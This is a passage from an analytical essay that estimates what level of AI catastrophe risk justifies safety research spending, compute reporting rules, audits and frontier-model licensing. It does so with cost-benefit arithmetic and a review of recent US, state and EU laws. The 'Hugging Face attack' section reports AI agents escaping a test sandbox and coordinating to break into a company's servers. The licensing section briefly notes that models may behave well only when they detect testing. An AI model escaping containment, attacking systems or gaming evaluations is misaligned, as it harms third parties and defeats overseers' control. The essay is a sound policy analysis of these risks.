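The simulations use the same formula, so their average is also too high. These corrections apply to the March 2025 draft. Jones's August 2025 slides repeat its parameters and results, and Jones still claims in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the cases considered. In a Stanford article, Gilson (2026) reports the same recommendation and puts it at more than $310 billion a year.

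Safety research could still be a good investment at a 1% risk. The required probability of 2.4% is based only on the lives of the people who pay. If Americans paid for research that reduced the risk of human extinction, it would protect about 24 times the US population. Counting all those lives equally lowers the required probability to about 0.1%.

The result also depends on how productive the first few billion dollars are. Jones's rougher calculation needs the same correction, which lowers its result from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18%, or about $56 billion. That is still 140 times the current budget, while the corrected model gives zero. They differ because the rougher calculation uses an η of 0.01, which means that doubling any budget, however small, removes about 0.7% of the risk. On the model's curve, by contrast, the first $4 billion is only slightly more productive than the thousandth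 $4 billion.

### The case for government spending

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Toby Ord's estimates, they put the combined risk at about 1.85% over the next decade, though they accept that the danger from AI and pandemics may come later.

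They expect the package to cost the US government less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%. The package therefore passes a cost-benefit test even if it counts only American lives. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the case doesn't depend on concern for future generations.

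Reducing a 1.85% risk by 0.1 percentage points eliminates about 5% of it, which makes the required probability about 1.1% per decade. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate, which would lower the required probability to about 0.23%. Also valuing each life at $11.8 million and using a 3% discount rate would bring it below 0.1%.

The 0.1 points is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. They ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match everything known about this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is plausible for the package as a whole, but AI safety and governance would receive at most $10 billion. Most of the money would go to biological defences, which Shulman and Thornley think could pay for themselves just by preventing pandemics like Covid. So the package could easily pass a cost-benefit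 test even if the AI research achieved nothing.

Their figures also allow a separate test of the AI spending. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 1% per decade. At that level, $10 billion of AI work breaks even if it removes about 0.15% of the risk. If it removed 1% of the risk, it would break even at a risk of about 0.15% per decade.

Governments have spent far less than such calculations would justify on at least one other risk of extinction. In *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the US has spent about $3 billion on finding and deflecting asteroids, and that this has halved the risk of an impact that would devastate the country. Over ten years, that implies a price of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

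Chevalier still accepts Jones's main conclusion that society should invest significantly in reducing AI risk. She suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge, or may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of all the individual deaths. Countries can also benefit from one another's spending without contributing. Of these three explanations, only the public's view of extinction would be a reason to lower L. The other two would help explain why governments spend too little.

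### What would doubling the budget achieve?

Doubling the current budget would cost another $4 billion over ten years. The table shows the required probability under three assumptions about what that money would achieve, with each life valued at $10 million and no discounting.

| Assumption about productivity | Share of the risk removed | p*, counting only Americans | p*, counting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
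| Jones's baseline curve | 0.0045% | 2.6% | 0.11% |
| Average for Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.054% | 0.22% | 0.009% |
| Jones's guess that η is 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.017% | 0.0007% |

The highest required probability in each column is about 150 times the lowest, and no measurement shows which assumption is closest. In a discussion of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post claiming a shortfall of more than a thousandfold, one reader asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar. Jones included this number in the model but had no data to estimate it from. Asteroid defence is easier to assess because, as Chevalier notes, the technology is better defined. NASA showed in 2022 that it could change an asteroid's path. AI researchers can measure whether a method makes a model deceive people less often in tests, but nobody knows how much that reduces the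 probability of catastrophe.

Donors can also choose other causes, such as global health, where saving a life may cost far less than the $10 million used in US policy. If a donor could save a life elsewhere for $10,000, every required probability in the table would be a thousand times higher. For a donor who counts everyone, the required probability would be 0.7% under the third assumption and above 100% under the first. Counting future generations as well would lower these figures.

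### Diminishing returns and too few researchers

Much larger budgets would need a higher risk to justify them, even if the next few billion dollars were well spent. Suppose η is 0.01 at every scale, the most favourable assumption in the table. Each tenfold increase in the budget then removes a little over 2% of the risk, but costs ten times as much as the one before. If only American lives count, increasing spending from $400 million to $4 billion a year requires a probability of catastrophe of about 0.05%. Increasing it to $40 billion requires 0.5%, and then to $400 billion requires 5%. That last budget is a little over 1% of US GDP, close to the minimum Jones recommends. If everyone's life counts, the final increase requires only about 0.2%.

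Returns could fall faster than this if there aren't enough people to do the work. Spending $400 million on 1,100 researchers comes to about $360,000 each, including computing and other costs. At the same rate, $40 billion a year would support 110,000 researchers. Universities and companies would need years to train or recruit that many, and until then much of the extra money would go to higher pay for the same people. Some of the money could buy computing power or attract scientists from other parts of AI.

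The supply of researchers limits how fast a safety budget can usefully grow. This limit is not fixed, since the field has grown a great deal since 2017, but it could soon matter more if philanthropy expands. PierreChuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in philanthropic assets and asks how much of the share that reaches AI safety could be used well.

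### Can safety research increase the risk?

Some safety research also makes AI more capable or useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research. It also helped turn language models into popular products, which attracted more investment in building stronger ones. If faster progress leaves less time to solve safety problems, research like this could increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

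In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, the economist Lashkari asks whether investment in safety can be separated from the pace of AI development. The reader who asked about risk reduction per dollar also pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of making the danger worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might backfire. Jones's 10 million simulations leave out this possibility, since spending in them either reduces the risk or has no effect.

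A minority of harmful projects can greatly raise the required probability for a whole programme. Suppose 70% of a budget goes to projects that each remove one unit of risk, and 30% goes to projects of the same size that each add two. On average, the programme removes 0.7 units per project and adds 0.6, for a net reduction of 0.1. This is a seventh of the reduction it would achieve if the harmful projects had no effect, so the required probability is seven times higher. If the harmful share rose to 35%, the programme would increase risk overall.

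Safety research can add to the risk by speeding up AI, but its small share of AI spending limits the harm it is likely to do. Lashkari puts AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, or roughly $300 billion a year. If a dollar of safety research contributes a tenth as much to capabilities as a dollar of other AI spending, doubling a $400 million safety budget adds about 0.013% to the total effort. If the risk rises by the same proportion, the increase would outweigh the 0.0045% reduction from Jones's baseline curve, but would cancel only about a fiftieth of the 0.7% reduction under the more favourable assumption. However, one widely useful discovery could speed up AI far out of proportion to its share of the budget, as human feedback did.

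Funders can reduce this danger by choosing projects carefully. A test that detects whether a model is hiding a dangerous ability probably helps developers less in building stronger models than a general method for making models follow instructions. But the general method may also do more to prevent a catastrophe, so a programme that avoids everything that improves capabilities could have little effect on the risk.

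## How much risk justifies compute reporting rules?

A compute reporting rule doesn't make companies wait for permission, so it delays no product, and its cost, C, is mostly staff time. But a report doesn't make an AI system safer by itself, so the rule's effectiveness, e, depends on what officials and others do with the information.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, proposed such a rule in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau of any training run using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and of any new computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. The notice would also cover plans for the next six months. The company would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about its training plans, its security, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it),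 and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour.

A company can calculate the size of a training run in advance by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. A cluster at the bureau's threshold would perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days at its theoretical maximum speed, or about five weeks at a third of that speed. Nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, so a government that wants advance notice needs a measure like this.

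### Who has to report, and what does it cost?

The bureau estimated that complying with the rule would take all new respondents a combined 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time. It gave no cost in dollars, but at $200 an hour, compliance would cost $1 million a year.

The proposal relied on Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau issued a final rule. The federal government does not currently regulate the development of frontier models, the most advanced AI models, according to Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, but the European Union, California and New York do.

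California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which developers it covers, but the reports it requires are mainly about danger. As National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains, covered developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

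New York's RAISE Act has the same two thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By late November 2026, the state had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced an AI enforcement unit, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will, and must also report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers began a year later.

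Estimates of the burden are harder to find for these broader laws. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says that large developers in New York will have to pay assessments to the state, but gives no amount. If ten companies each employed 30 people full-time on reporting, at $300,000 a person, the total would be $90 million a year. $100 million is therefore a cautious figure for testing whether reporting is worthwhile, and is a hundred times the cost of the hours in the federal estimate.

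### What is a report worth?

A report reduces risk only if someone makes a different decision because of it. An official might order more tests, warn other companies about a flaw, or act a month sooner. The rule's effectiveness, e, is the chance that a report changes a decision, multiplied by the share of that year's risk that the new decision would remove. If the chance is 1% and the share is 10%, e is 0.1%.

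If only American lives count, the loss from extinction is $3.4 quadrillion. Multiplying this by 0.1% gives $3.4 trillion, so a rule costing $100 million a year has a required probability, p*, of about 0.003% a year, or 1 in 34,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is about 0.1% a year, more than thirty times the required level. The sceptical group in the Forecasting Research Institute's exercise put the risk at 0.12% by 2100, which is about 0.0016% a year if spread evenly. At that risk, the rule is not quite justified if only American lives count, but it is easily justified if everyone's do, because p* is then about 0.0001% a year.

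The table shows how p* changes if the rule costs more or achieves less, again counting only Americans.

| Cost per year | e = 0.1% | e = 0.01% | e = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.00003% | 0.0003% | 0.003% |
| $100 million | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| $1 billion | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| $10 billion | 0.3% | 3% | 29% |

At a risk of 0.1% a year, the $100 million rule breaks even if there is a 1 in 3,400 chance that it leads to a decision removing a tenth of the risk. That is a low bar, but it depends on the enormous loss from extinction. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include events that cause $1 billion in damage. If the rule prevents 0.1% of such events (e = 0.1%), it saves an average of $1 million for each one that would otherwise happen, so it would have to prevent a much larger share of these smaller disasters for them to justify its cost.

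The example also leaves out the cost of the decisions that reports lead to. Suppose reports prompt a $10 billion response in one year out of every hundred, whether or not the danger is real. That adds an average of $100 million a year and doubles p* to 0.006%. With a $1 trillion response, p* rises to 0.3%, a hundred times the original figure.

Good reports can also make a response cheaper. If only one of ten developers has a dangerous model and a safeguard costs $10 billion per developer, a government that doesn't know which model is dangerous has to spend $100 billion to be sure of covering it. If reports identify the developer, the same protection costs $10 billion, and the probability needed to justify the safeguard falls by 90%.

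Supporters of reporting rules emphasise this use of information. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

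### The Hugging Face attack

An incident in July 2026 showed how much information can matter and how easily a reporting rule can fail to collect it. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local. At a hearing in August, a California emergency services official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

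LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought the law was far from clear. It noted that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, and that three of the four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the attack probably wouldn't have had to be reported under EU law either, because "serious harm to property" seems to mean physical damage.

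OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway. California's attorney general opened an investigation and later sued the company, alleging that it had tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI promised stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

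This is good evidence that news of an incident can change what companies and officials do, even when nobody has died. It is much weaker evidence for SB 53, since the information came out voluntarily. A wider reporting duty would help only with incidents that companies would otherwise disclose late or not at all. If they would promptly disclose half of the important ones anyway, e halves and p* doubles. The attorney general called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so there may be much left to learn. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

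### Is computing power a good measure of danger?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, opposed the federal rule's thresholds. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) accepted that data on the AI industry would help the government, but called computing power a poor standard for risk because some highly capable models use less of it. It also argued that the rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately, since they don't fit traditional forms of ownership.

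This objection gets stronger as developers learn to do more with less computing. A developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. An earlier version of the RAISE Act covered some distilled models if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the process, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. The final version requires more than 10^26 operations for coverage, as Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains. Cheaper computing will also bring more companies over a fixed threshold, including some whose models pose little danger.

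Both problems raise p*, but probably not by enough to make a cheap rule unjustified. If half the risk comes from models below the threshold, e is at most half what it would be with full coverage, and p* in the main example rises to 0.006%. Companies with harmless models would each lose about 330 hours of staff time a year, by the bureau's estimate, if 15 companies report. Mistakenly covering a harmless model under a licensing law could keep a useful product off the market, so the case for a better measure is much stronger there.

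Officials can also change the threshold. The bureau planned to update its technical conditions as AI advanced. According to the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Technology may advise legislators on redefining which developers the law covers. But a threshold based on capability test results would be triggered too late to give notice of a training run. A government might therefore reasonably use computing power to decide who reports, and then use test results to decide what to do next.

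### Leaks and unread reports

A reporting rule can also increase the risk of catastrophe if the information it collects leaks. The bureau called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive". A file listing the largest computing clusters, their owners and their security measures would help a foreign government trying to steal a model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a leak that raises that year's risk of catastrophe by 5%. On average, the possibility of a leak then raises the risk by 0.05%. If the rule would otherwise reduce the risk by 0.1%, this halves its effectiveness, e, and doubles p*. If a leak would raise the risk by 10% instead, e falls to zero and no level of risk justifies the rule.

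Governments can reduce this danger by collecting less information. A summary of a company's tests is less useful to a thief than a description of its defences. Incident reports under SB 53 are exempt from public-records laws, and the state publishes only an anonymised annual account, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. But this secrecy also prevents outside researchers from spotting problems in the reports.

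Even a perfectly secure report is useless if nobody reads or understands it. New York's new AI office announced its first full-time employee in September 2026, about three months before developers' main duties begin, though it could also draw on existing staff in the state's financial regulator. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help it review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. If officials have the time and skill to act on only one useful report in ten, e falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and p* rises to 0.03%. If spending another $20 million a year on reviewers let officials act on five in ten, p* would fall to about 0.007%.

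Companies may also leave out what officials most need to know. SB 53 requires developers to explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks but sets no standard for doing so, and its maximum fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer it classes as "large". The federal proposal had weaker penalties still, at most $10,000 and a year in prison for wilful failure to respond, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future*. In its comments on the proposal, the Future of Life Institute asked for a registry of AI chips, which would let officials check companies' reports against a second source.

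A law that overlaps with an existing one should be judged by its added cost and the additional risk it removes. New York's shorter deadline could matter in an emergency, but much of the information the state collects will repeat what companies already send to California. If the New York law costs another $100 million a year and removes only another 0.01% of the risk, the probability of catastrophe needed to justify it is 0.03%, ten times that needed to justify the first law. SB 53 provides one way to avoid such duplication by allowing California to accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict.

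### Do reporting rules lead to heavier ones?

Opponents of regulation can accept that reporting is cheap and still oppose it because it may lead to licensing. A government can impose a licence more easily once it has a list of developers, a specialist office and a legal definition of a frontier model. Suppose a reporting rule raises the chance of a useless licensing law by 5 percentage points, and that law would cost $100 billion a year. This adds an expected $5 billion a year to the rule's cost, which raises p* from 0.003% to 0.15%.

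Recent events give this worry some support. A year after SB 53, California passed two laws on independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. New York's governor was considering adding emergency shutdown mechanisms to the RAISE Act more than three months before it took effect, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). But the Hugging Face attack happened shortly before both developments, and could have led to stricter proposals even without a reporting law. After the attack, OpenAI wanted SB 53 strengthened, although it had previously opposed the law.

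The objection also assumes that the later rules would be bad. If a licensing law would be worth its cost, reporting has the added benefit of making that law more likely. Reports could also show that a proposed restriction is unnecessary, or that a narrower one would be enough. A legislature worried that reporting will lead to heavier regulation could adopt the reporting rule but require a separate vote, with a new estimate of costs and benefits, before anyone uses the reports to decide which models may go ahead.

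## How much risk justifies licensing frontier AI?

Under a licensing law, a developer has to wait for official permission before it trains or releases a frontier model. Officials can therefore stop a dangerous model before the public uses it, which a reporting rule doesn't let them do. But the wait can also keep useful products off the market and new companies out of it, so most of the cost, C, is likely to be indirect.

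*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023), which set out an early version of the idea, distinguishes a deployment licence, which a company needs before wide release, from a development licence, which it needs before training. A deployment licence alone may come too late, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies often use new models internally first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, so a deployment licence alone might not have prevented the attack.

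Anderljung and colleagues wanted licensing only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other kinds of regulation looked inadequate. They thought licensing could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023. On that view, the risk was still below p*, the probability needed to justify licensing, but might later exceed it.

### From application to approval

*Certified Safe* (2024) describes a full licensing process, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves new aircraft. A company first tells the licensing agency how much computing power it plans to use. If the total is well below 10^26 operations, the process normally ends there.

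A company planning a larger run applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its training data, the safety measures, and the security of the data centre. It also predicts what the model will be able to do at several points during training. A board of officials and independent experts checks the application, and the predictions determine how strict the precautions must be. The company may have to pause training if its predictions are too low, but predictions that are too high make it pay for precautions it doesn't need.

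During training, the agency lists the requirements for release and the company plans experiments to show that the model meets them. The company then runs the experiments and the board checks the results. If the model passes, the agency approves it for particular uses, with continuing safeguards. *Certified Safe* also proposes letting the agency order recalls. A recall could work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for one whose weights the public has already downloaded.

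The experiments are the weakest part of the plan. Engineers can load an aircraft wing until it breaks, but an AI model might behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. *Certified Safe* accepts that nobody has a complete list of requirements for safe release, or reliable ways to show that a model meets them. By contrast, US nuclear reactor operators must show that the risk of core damage is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, according to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*. An AI licensing agency would have no such number to check and would have to rely more on judgment.

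### Audits and powers to block a model

Mandatory audits fall between reporting and licensing. Illinois passed the first US state law to require them, SB 315, in July 2026. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

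Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. An annual compliance audit can reveal that a company has ignored its own safety plan, but it doesn't determine whether a particular model is safe enough to release, so it causes little delay. If ten developers each spend $50 million a year on audits, including their own staff time, and the audits remove 1% of the risk, p* is about 0.0015% a year, counting only American lives.

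Bills in Congress would go further than Illinois. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 required audits every six months, with full access to a company's records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would have the government license auditors instead of models and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), reports that one of the bill's two main sponsors was rewriting it in November, after Democrats won both houses of Congress.

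Senate negotiators considered letting the federal government block the release of unsafe models, though developers could have challenged a block in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could also have demanded proof of reasonable precautions and sent government auditors to test products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The talks had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

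An earlier Senate bill, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is often close to licensing in effect. It would forbid developers to release an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. But a developer that took part could release its model even if the tests went badly. Hawley and Blumenthal had proposed licensing in 2023, but this bill leaves it as a possible recommendation in a later report to Congress. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) supports the bill as a foundation for governing AI and a way to keep the government informed.

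Licensing holds back every model until officials approve it, while a power to block delays only the models they stop. If every model needs a three-month review, the average delay is three months. If officials instead block one model in twenty for three months, the average delay is less than five days. A power to block is therefore much less costly, but it only works if officials can recognise a dangerous model in time, and some of the rules that would help them do so are also costly.

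### Direct costs

The June draft would have given the federal office overseeing AI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year. That office would have supervised audits and tests. A full licensing agency would probably cost more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, spends roughly $1 billion a year.

Applicants might spend even more than the agency. NuScale, an American company that designs small nuclear reactors, says it spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work preparing its first application for approval of a reactor design. Ten AI applications a year at that price would cost $5 billion. This is probably too high, since much of NuScale's spending went to engineering analysis of a physical plant. At $50 million each, ten applications would cost $500 million. Including the agency's budget, direct costs would plausibly be $1 billion to $6 billion a year.

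### New entrants and existing companies

An application costs about the same whether the applicant is large or small. According to *Certified Safe*, the most expensive training runs cost about $100 million in 2024, and trends pointed to $1 billion by 2027. A $50 million application would add 5% to the cost of a $1 billion run, while a $500 million one would add 50%. Waiting is also harder for a new company, which has to pay its staff during the review without any sales, while an established one can keep selling its older models.

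The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, shows how much compliance costs can affect small companies. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the regulation caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Their model of the market implies that the long-run benefit to users fell by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

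Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside companies that supplied them with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted longer in advertising.

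The app study is a poor guide to how many AI companies a licence would drive out. The GDPR applies even to a student who writes an app that collects personal data from Europeans. A licence required only for models trained with at least 10^26 operations would exempt small developers and almost all companies that build products on other firms' models. Supporters of licensing add that very few companies can afford frontier training. Stan names only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the US companies with the most advanced models.

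This is a good reply to the claim that licensing would destroy a large, competitive market. But if there are only three leading companies, keeping out a fourth could matter more than losing thousands of apps. The website study is more relevant to AI than the app study, because businesses might prefer suppliers that already hold licences. Small developers may also lose their exemption as computing gets cheaper. *Certified Safe* warns that the agency could then receive more applications than it can handle. Raising the threshold would solve that problem but let more capable models avoid review. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help smaller companies comply.

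When weaker competition raises prices, the loss to society is smaller than the extra amount customers pay, because shareholders receive most of that money. Standard cost-benefit analysis counts the loss from products that people no longer buy and improvements that companies no longer make. Suppose new models add $400 billion a year in value for their users. If weaker competition reduces that value by 0.25%, society loses $1 billion a year, and if it reduces it by 10%, society loses $40 billion a year.

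Existing companies may also try to shape the rules. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate in 2023 that the company supported licensing requirements for AI. Critics suspect that such companies want protection from competitors. President Trump has drawn a different conclusion from their support for regulation. According to WLRN, he asked when industry leaders had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them. They may do so because they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more.

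Companies can also use their influence to weaken a review. *Free to Build* (aicentral, 2026) reports that a draft White House order included a 90-day review before release, and that the administration shelved it in May 2026 after lobbying from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The order that President Trump signed in June asks companies to voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days. The lobbying worked against a possible barrier to entry and reduced the cost of the policy, but it probably also made the policy less effective.

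### What does delay cost?

A review delays only the improvement from a new model, because people can still use the old ones. The annual cost is the value that each year's new models add, multiplied by the average delay in years. If new models add $400 billion, a week's delay costs about $8 billion a year and 30 days costs $33 billion, compared with the $100 billion calculated earlier for three months. Mistakes by the agency can raise the average delay a lot. Wrongly holding back a tenth of this value for a year costs as much as delaying all of it by about five weeks.

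Drug regulation provides the best evidence on both sides of this trade. In 1938, the United States began requiring evidence of safety before a drug could be sold, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed more than 100 people. In the early 1960s, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve thalidomide, which caused thousands of birth defects in other countries. *Certified Safe* puts the number of US cases at 17. Congress strengthened the law in 1962 and required companies to show that new drugs worked.

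*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after 1962, compared with the number that earlier trends predicted. The drug approval law passed that year may not explain the whole decline, which had already begun, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Still, an approval rule that prevents visible harm can also delay or discourage treatments that patients don't know they have missed.

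In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees to fund faster reviews. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs brought benefits worth 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. It also estimated that faster reviews caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life, based on drugs that were approved under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. By these estimates, the benefits were at least two and a half times as large as the harm.

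For AI, the study supports spending generously on reviewers. In the $400 billion example, an agency that spent an extra $1 billion a year and cut 30 days from every review would save 33 times what it spent. The study gives much less support for lenient AI reviews. The FDA can withdraw a drug after it harms some patients and learn from the mistake. Nobody could do that after human extinction, so an AI agency should accept more delay than the FDA for the same reduction in the chance of an error.

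Safety reviews in nuclear power can take years. US regulators accepted NuScale's application in March 2017 and finished their main safety review in 2020, but didn't certify the design until January 2023. A six-year wait for frontier AI models would amount to a moratorium, and would cost $2.4 trillion a year in the same example. Even if the licence removed 10% of the risk, p* would be about 0.7% a year.

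AI reviews should be faster than that. They don't require building a power station, and much of the work in the process *Certified Safe* describes happens while the model is still training. Licensing is also only part of why nuclear power became so expensive. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) analysed five decades of US data and found that more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising labour. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.

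### How entrenchment can count twice

A licence works only if it covers the dangerous models, reviewers recognise them, and a refusal reduces the danger. Suppose 40% of the risk comes from models that the law could stop in time. If reviewers recognise half of these, and half of the refusals lead to a lasting fix, the effectiveness, e, is 40% × 50% × 50%, or 10%.

The agency could become too close to the companies it regulates, which economists call regulatory capture. Its staff may depend on the companies for expertise, or hope to work for them later. If reviewers recognise only one dangerous model in ten, e falls from 10% to 2% and p* rises fivefold. Capture might also produce rules that keep out competitors, which raises C. Both effects belong in the calculation because higher prices for customers and missed dangerous models are separate harms.

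Aviation shows that strict licensing can work well and still be vulnerable to regulatory capture. *Certified Safe* points out that US commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2022, with over ten million flights a year. But this figure leaves out the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAXs in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The FAA had approved the aircraft and had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work.

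Anderljung and colleagues suggest several defences, including independent experts, rotating roles within the agency, and a waiting period before former officials can work for the companies they regulated. These defences cost little compared with a three-month delay, but the agency would still have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world. Anderljung and colleagues also warn that badly designed regulation could burden AI safety research, and so worsen the problem it was meant to solve.

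Concentration can also create its own danger. Experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues thought centralized power was about as likely as misaligned AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Suppose licensing cuts the risk from misalignment by a fifth but leaves control of AI in so few hands that the risk from centralized power rises by a tenth. If these were the only two risks and could be added together, the increase would cancel about half of the reduction, and e would be roughly 5% instead of 10%.

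The effect could go the other way. *Certified Safe* argues that competition rewards companies for neglecting safety, and that a growing number of developers makes this worse. A few licensed companies might race less and be easier to supervise. This would raise e, so the barrier that harms customers could also help prevent a catastrophe. The direction of the effect depends a lot on whether the greater danger is a reckless company or an overly powerful one.

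Supporters also argue that only approval before release can stop a harmful model before anyone gets hurt. This is a strong argument against relying on lawsuits, since no court could make a company pay for human extinction, and liability beyond the value of a company's assets doesn't deter it any further. The argument is weaker against giving officials the power to block a model, which they can also do before release. Licensing has an advantage over that power only when officials would otherwise fail to notice the danger in time.

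### A range for the required probability

The table combines these assumptions. The low case has inexpensive applications, little effect on competition and an average delay of one week. The high case has applications as expensive as NuScale's, much weaker competition, a three-month delay and a captured agency.

| | Low indirect costs | High indirect costs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs per year | $1 billion | $6 billion |
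| Weaker competition | $1 billion | $40 billion |
| Delay | $8 billion | $100 billion |
| Total | $10 billion | $146 billion |
| Effectiveness | 10% | 2% |
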